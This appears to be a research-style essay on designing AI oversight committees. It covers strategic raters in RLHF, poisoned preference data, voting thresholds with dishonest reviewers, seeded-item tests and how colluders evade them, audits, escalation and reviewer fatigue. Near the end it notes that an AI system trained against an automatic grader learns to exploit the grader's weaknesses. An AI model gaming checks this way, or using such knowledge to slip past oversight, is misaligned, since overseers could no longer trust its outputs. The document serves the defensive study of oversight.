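The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of AI responses and say which they prefer. The developer uses their answers to estimate what people value, then trains the AI system to produce more of it. There is no approval threshold, so a single dishonest rater can change what the system learns.

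In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study raters who misreport their preferences to get a system they like better. One of their examples has two raters and two possible responses. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about humour. Response A scores 1/2 on both qualities, while response B scores 3/4 for brevity and 0 for humour. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 3/4.

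Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes brevity. Her reported preferences give A a value of 0, so its total falls to 1/2 and B wins. Her actual benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the other rater's falls from 1/2 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce the average benefit from near its maximum to almost zero, however many raters there are. Collecting more data does not prevent this.

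A developer might therefore want a strategyproof method, under which no rater can gain by misreporting. But with *n* raters, any such method may achieve only 1/*n* of the best possible benefit in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options, and either can be very bad for everyone else.

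### What the median method costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by accepting a small incentive to lie and assuming, roughly, that the AI system can adjust each relevant quality of its responses independently of the others. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each quality, and trains the system cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Exaggerating a preference gains little, because a median depends on which values are above and below it, not on how extreme they are.

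Let *d* be the number of qualities and *m* the number of comparisons that each rater makes. The most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*m*), so four times as many comparisons halve the incentive. It also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the system might learn to do, since a lie could push it towards unusual behaviour. The loss in average benefit, compared with the best possible system, is at most roughly proportional to

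√(*d*/*n*) + *n*√(*d*/*m*).

The first term comes from using a median when the aim is to maximise the average benefit, and it shrinks as raters join. The second comes from errors in estimating what each rater wants, and it grows with the number of raters. Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second. To keep the second term from growing, each rater would have to make 16 times as many comparisons, so the total would be 64 times as large. The extra factor of *n* remains even if all the raters want the same thing.

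These theorems cover only raters whose preferences follow a simple linear formula, and they consider only one rater's decision to lie at a time. The method gives no guarantee against raters who collude, whereas most of the limits for committees assume that dishonest members do collude.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two other strategyproof approaches, again for raters with linear preferences. One holds a separate vote on each choice the AI system will face. Since a rater can only say which option she prefers, she can't gain influence by exaggerating how much she cares. With majority rule, this restores the protection of a threshold, because a minority can't change a choice on which all the other raters agree.

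The other approach is a random dictatorship, in which the system follows one rater chosen by lot. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average effect of this method without a lottery. If 10% of raters are dishonest, they have a 10% weight in the result. They can't take over the whole system, but an honest majority can't eliminate their influence. The paper doesn't address the problem of estimating preferences from imperfect data, which accounts for much of the median method's disadvantage.

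### When part of the training data is corrupt

Another line of research makes no assumptions about what dishonest raters want. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker inspect all the training data and change a fraction ε of it in any way. The paper considers several interacting AI agents and measures error by how much they could still gain by changing their behaviour individually.

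If the original data covers all the relevant kinds of behaviour well, the upper limit on the error due to corruption grows almost in proportion to ε, the corrupted fraction. If the data covers only the best joint behaviour and the ways that one agent at a time might depart from it, the limit grows with √ε. Cutting the corrupted fraction from 4% to 1% then halves the limit, whereas with good coverage the limit falls to about a quarter. The theorems again assume linear preferences, and the actual error may be smaller than these limits. Two of the three methods analysed would also take too long to compute in practice. The third is faster but achieves only a weaker form of stability among the agents.

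In both cases, a single corrupted comparison weakens the guarantee. By contrast, a committee of nine with *q* = 5 and perfectly accurate honest members makes no mistakes even with four dishonest members.

The fraction ε is also a share of comparisons, not people, so it can be much larger than the dishonest share of raters. On Community Notes, for example, people who rate collaborative notes are almost four times as active as other raters. If 5% of a developer's raters were dishonest and were more active than the others by the same ratio, they would supply about 16% of the training data. A developer can narrow this gap by limiting how many comparisons it uses from each rater.

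## Choosing the size and threshold when the dishonest share is unknown

An organisation must choose *n* and *q* before it has any votes to learn from, and usually without knowing how many of its reviewers are dishonest. It can start by assigning a loss to each kind of error and looking for the threshold with the lowest expected loss.

### Weighing false approvals against false blocks

Let *b* be the share of outputs that are bad, *A* the cost of a false approval and *B* the cost of a false block. The expected loss per output is

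*b* × *A* × (false approval rate) + (1 − *b*) × *B* × (false block rate).

The earlier committee of nine has two dishonest members, who always vote wrongly, and seven honest ones with *p* = 0.8. At *q* = 6, a bad output passes if at least four of the seven honest members make a mistake, and a good one fails if at least two do. The last three columns give the loss, measured in false blocks, over 100 outputs, half of them bad.

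| *q* | False approvals | False blocks | Loss if *A* = *B* | Loss if *A* = 10*B* | Loss if *A* = 20*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.8% | 14.8% | 14.8 | 81.4 | 155.4 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 42.3% | 22.8 | 37.8 | 54.5 |
| 7 | 0.5% | 79.0% | 39.7 | 41.9 | 44.2 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 100% | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 |

A simple majority is best when the two errors are equally bad, *q* = 6 when a false approval is ten times as bad as the other error, and *q* = 7 when it is 20 times as bad. Above about 45 times, the organisation would do better to refuse every output unread.

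The frequency of bad outputs matters as much as the harm they do. If only one output in ten is bad, a simple majority is best even when a false approval is 20 times as harmful as a false block. But an attacker can submit more bad outputs than usual, so a value of *b* measured in months without an attack may be too low.

The best threshold also depends on what the dishonest members want. If the two approve everything instead of always voting wrongly, they help good outputs pass, and *q* = 7 blocks only 14.8% of good outputs. If approving a bad output is treated as ten times as bad as blocking a good one, *q* = 7 becomes the best choice.

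Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that the best threshold never falls as the loss from a false approval grows. They tested choosing the threshold based on such losses, using votes by 28 language models, not people, in four tasks with known answers. They estimated error rates from half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. Choosing the threshold this way, as if errors were independent, reduced the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50 on their scale. Allowing for shared errors changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the average loss only slightly further, to 50.77.

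They also point out that unanimous approval can be weak evidence if members err together more often on bad outputs than on good ones. Suppose nine honest members with *p* = 0.8 err independently, except that a tenth of bad outputs contain a forgery that fools them all. An 8–1 vote is then about 18,000 times as likely for a good output as for a bad one, but a 9–0 vote is only 1.3 times as likely, so raising *q* to 9 would do little good.

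### What extra members buy

A committee of 27 with six dishonest members has the same dishonest share as the committee of nine. With *p* = 0.8 and independent errors, it does much better:

| *q* | False approvals | False blocks | Loss if *A* = *B* | Loss if *A* = 10*B* | Loss if *A* = 20*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3 | 23.7 | 45.2 |
| 15 | 1.4% | 10.9% | 6.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
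| 16 | 0.4% | 23.1% | 11.7 | 13.6 | 15.6 |

If a false approval is ten times as harmful as a false block, the larger committee reduces the lowest achievable loss per 100 outputs from the equivalent of 37.8 false blocks to 12.6. It also needs 18 more votes per output, or 1,800 more per 100 outputs. The larger committee is therefore worth having only if the burden of one vote is less than about 1.4% of the harm from a false block.

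An organisation should calculate these rates directly instead of relying on general guarantees, which can be very loose. *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI services, gives an example in which honest auditors each err 30% of the time. Its formula puts the upper limit on the error rate of a majority vote at 57% with seven auditors and 19% with 21. The exact rates are 12.6% and 2.6%.

### Testing members with seeded items

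These calculations require values for *f* and *p*, and ordinary votes may not reveal either. A reviewer who approves 74% of outputs could be a perfect judge if 74% of them are good, or could be right 80% of the time if 90% are good. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that when the reliability of people checking AI answers is unknown, one verdict per answer generally isn't enough to work out how many answers are correct. The organisation therefore needs repeated reviews, expert rulings or further assumptions.

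Seeded items, whose correct verdicts the organisation already knows, provide such a reference. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends inserting known-bad outputs and near misses into the approval queue. For real past cases, it suggests establishing the correct verdict with plenty of time, then seeing what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

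If a committee refuses all *m* bad seeded items, the organisation can be 95% confident that its false approval rate on similar outputs is below about 3/*m*. It takes 59 items to show that the rate is below 5% and 299 to show that it is below 1%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, had a second AI model recheck 40 verdicts, and it agreed with all of them. The study notes that this only puts the disagreement rate below about 7%, and that the two models may share errors.

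Strict thresholds are especially hard to verify. To show that its false approval rate is below 0.5%, a committee must review about 600 bad items and approve none of them. A committee with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only one time in 20. Measuring one member's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 250 items when *p* is near 0.8. The organisation also needs to test with good items to measure false blocks.

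Seeded items quickly expose a member who approves everything. An honest member with *p* = 0.8 would approve five bad items in a row only about once in 3,000 times. The test can't distinguish carelessness from corruption, but this hardly matters for setting a threshold, because the votes have the same effect.

A dishonest member who recognises the seeded items can pass by voting correctly on them. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey, reports this weakness in systems that use test questions to detect fake identities. If the two dishonest members in the committee of nine did this, the organisation might conclude that *f* = 0 and expect a simple majority to approve 2.0% of bad outputs. The true figure would be 14.8% on the outputs the pair cared about.

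Even if members can't tell seeded items from ordinary work, someone who wants to get one particular output approved can vote honestly on everything else, including every test. Seeded items can therefore give a good estimate of *p*, but they reveal only the dishonest members who misbehave routinely.

### Agreement statistics and audits

Agreement between reviewers is cheaper to measure, since it requires no correct verdicts. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

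(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of outputs and agree on 90% of them. If they voted at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time, so kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

High agreement does not show that reviewers are right. Two members who err independently agree 68% of the time whether *p* = 0.8 or *p* = 0.2, and colluders who always vote together have perfect agreement. James adds that tight deadlines may raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgements, while low agreement may mean that the cases are ambiguous. A sudden change in agreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't give a value for *f* or *p*.

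An audit rechecks a random sample of past decisions, ideally with more time and better evidence than the committee had. Such audits seem to be uncommon in dataset annotation, a related field. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of publications on datasets with human labels reported an error rate. The median reported rate was 6%.

Auditors miss errors too, so they need larger samples. If an auditor catches every bad decision, a clean sample of 59 is enough to show that fewer than 5% are bad. If the auditor misses half of them, the clean sample has to be about 119, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). Auditing only approvals would also leave the false blocks uncounted.

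Unlike seeded items, audits cover real decisions, and members can't tell in advance which ones will be included. If auditors recheck 5% of decisions, someone who votes dishonestly on 20 outputs has a 64% chance of having at least one of those votes audited. But someone who does it once has only a 5% chance, and the audit happens after the output has taken effect.

### Choosing a threshold for several values of *f*

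An organisation can rarely measure *f*, but it can compare how each threshold performs across the values it considers plausible. The table gives the loss for a committee of nine with *p* = 0.8, when half the outputs are bad and a false approval counts ten times as much as a false block. As before, dishonest members always vote wrongly.

| *q* | *f* = 0 | *f* = 1 | *f* = 2 | *f* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
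| 5 | 10.8 | 31.0 | 81.4 | 189.6 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 15.4 | 37.8 | 86.3 |
| 7 | 13.2 | 25.4 | 41.9 | 58.5 |

The best threshold is *q* = 6 whether zero, one or two members are dishonest, so the organisation can choose it without knowing which is the case. The loss, however, rises more than sixfold between *f* = 0 and *f* = 2.

If three dishonest members are a serious possibility, *q* = 7 may be safer. Its loss is never more than ten false blocks above that of the best threshold in the table, while the loss for *q* = 6 is 28 above it when *f* = 3. If all four values of *f* are equally likely, *q* = 7 has a slightly lower average loss, 34.8 against 36.3 for *q* = 6. With three dishonest members, however, *q* = 7 blocks every good output. Refusing every output unread would give a loss of only 50, so an organisation that believes *f* = 3 needs a different committee.

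### Sending doubtful cases to a larger panel

An organisation can reserve a large committee for doubtful cases. For example, it could draw nine members at random for each output and let a majority decide, but send every 5–4 vote, in either direction, to a new panel of 27 from the same pool. Suppose that dishonest members always vote wrongly and honest ones vote correctly with probability *p* = 0.8.

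| | 20% of the pool dishonest | 50% of the pool dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, panel of nine only | 18.9% | 73.3% |
| Wrong decisions, close votes go to 27 | 8.5% | 84.0% |

With 20% dishonest, a randomly chosen member votes wrongly 36% of the time. Most wrong decisions then occur because the panel happens to include too many dishonest members or its honest members happen to make too many mistakes, and both are less likely in a larger panel. About 36% of outputs go to the larger panel, so each output gets 18.6 votes on average. A single panel of 19 would require about the same work but do slightly worse, getting 10.3% of decisions wrong.

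If 50% of members are dishonest, a randomly chosen member votes wrongly 60% of the time. Escalating from the first panel to the larger one then makes a wrong decision more likely.

When 20% of members are dishonest, escalating only refusals cuts false blocks from 18.9% to 1.3% but raises false approvals to 24.3%, because a bad output that is first refused can still be approved on escalation. That would suit an organisation only if wrongly refusing an output did more harm than wrongly approving one.

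*Accord* offers a series of appeals, from three jurors to panels of seven, 15 and 31. To hold a wrong verdict through all four panels, an attacker has to buy 30 votes in total, rather than the two needed for the first panel. This is true only if the losing side keeps appealing, and the attacker could pay it to stop. In AI oversight, the supplier of a refused output has a clear reason to appeal, but the people whom a bad output would harm may not know that it exists. Sending cases to the larger panels automatically avoids relying on those people to appeal.

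No rule based on disagreement can catch a mistake that everyone makes. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, has two separate teams label each entry and sends only conflicts to an expert. Its formula multiplies the teams' error rates, so if each team mislabels 5% of entries, at most 0.25% would end up mislabelled. This assumes that the teams err independently and that the expert is always right. If both teams misread a smudged name in the same way, the expert never sees that entry and the error remains.

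### More votes leave less time for each

Suppose an organisation has 300 outputs a day and 27 reviewers who work eight-hour days. If nine people review each output, each reviewer has 100 outputs to read and nearly five minutes for each. If all 27 review each output, they have about a minute and a half.

The larger committee loses its advantage if haste lowers accuracy enough. With a simple majority and the same dishonest share as before, the committee of 27 approves 4.3% of bad outputs at *p* = 0.8 but 27.7% at *p* = 0.7, which is almost twice the rate of the committee of nine at *p* = 0.8. The advantage disappears when *p* falls to about 0.745.

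Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a single reviewer who checks the actions of AI coding agents and gets tired. In one version, the reviewer was perfectly reliable for 25 reviews, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending all 125 actions to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. The best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so the simulation doesn't show where the limit is for real reviewers.

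Delays can also block good outputs that nobody has misjudged. In the simulation in *Living constitutions* (2026), a committee with limited capacity could not keep up with proposals and claims even when every participant was honest. In one kind of attack, the committee granted only 46% of genuine claims, mainly because false ones took up its time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the problem is worst when anyone can submit AI output. A hospital's fixed medical staff may be able to keep up with AI-assisted diagnoses because the hospital controls the caseload.

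Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that limit, they recommend slowing the AI system, pausing less important work or adding reviewers. They would also let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest working in shifts, and rotating people between tasks or between work with and without AI help. Neither source tests its recommendations on a review committee. An organisation could use seeded items to check whether accuracy falls towards the end of a shift.

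According to *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026), waiting for more votes is useful only because they might reverse the current lead. A committee of nine with *q* = 5 can therefore stop once either side has five votes. If each vote has a 64% chance of being correct, as in the pool with 20% dishonest members, the committee will need 7.2 votes on average instead of nine. The decision is the same as if all nine had voted, so dishonest members gain nothing by answering first.

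### Checks that do not depend on votes

If an output must also pass a test, even a captured committee cannot approve one that fails. For example, a program can run software against test cases or check whether a quotation appears in the cited source.

Suppose a test catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewers'. For the committee of nine with two dishonest members, false approvals at *q* = 5 fall from 14.8% to 1.5%, while false blocks rise from 14.8% to 16.5%. If a false approval counts as ten times as bad as a false block, the best threshold drops from *q* = 6 to *q* = 5, and the loss falls from 37.8 to 15.7. The test reduces the loss almost as much as tripling the committee would. Running it before the review would also remove nearly half the outputs from the reviewers' queue.

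Such tests are easiest to build for software. Reid and colleagues note that legal work needs a qualified person's assessment, and that a long-term plan has no known correct answer. If the test is another AI system, its reliability is in question. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that someone has to verify any checker that can make mistakes, because otherwise people are approving work that nobody has reviewed.

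A test may also become less useful if developers train the AI system to pass it. Reid and colleagues warn that training against an automatic grader encourages a system to exploit the grader's weaknesses. If the test in the example then caught only half of bad outputs, the loss at *q* = 5 would rise from 15.7 to 45.3, and the organisation would do better to return to *q* = 6.
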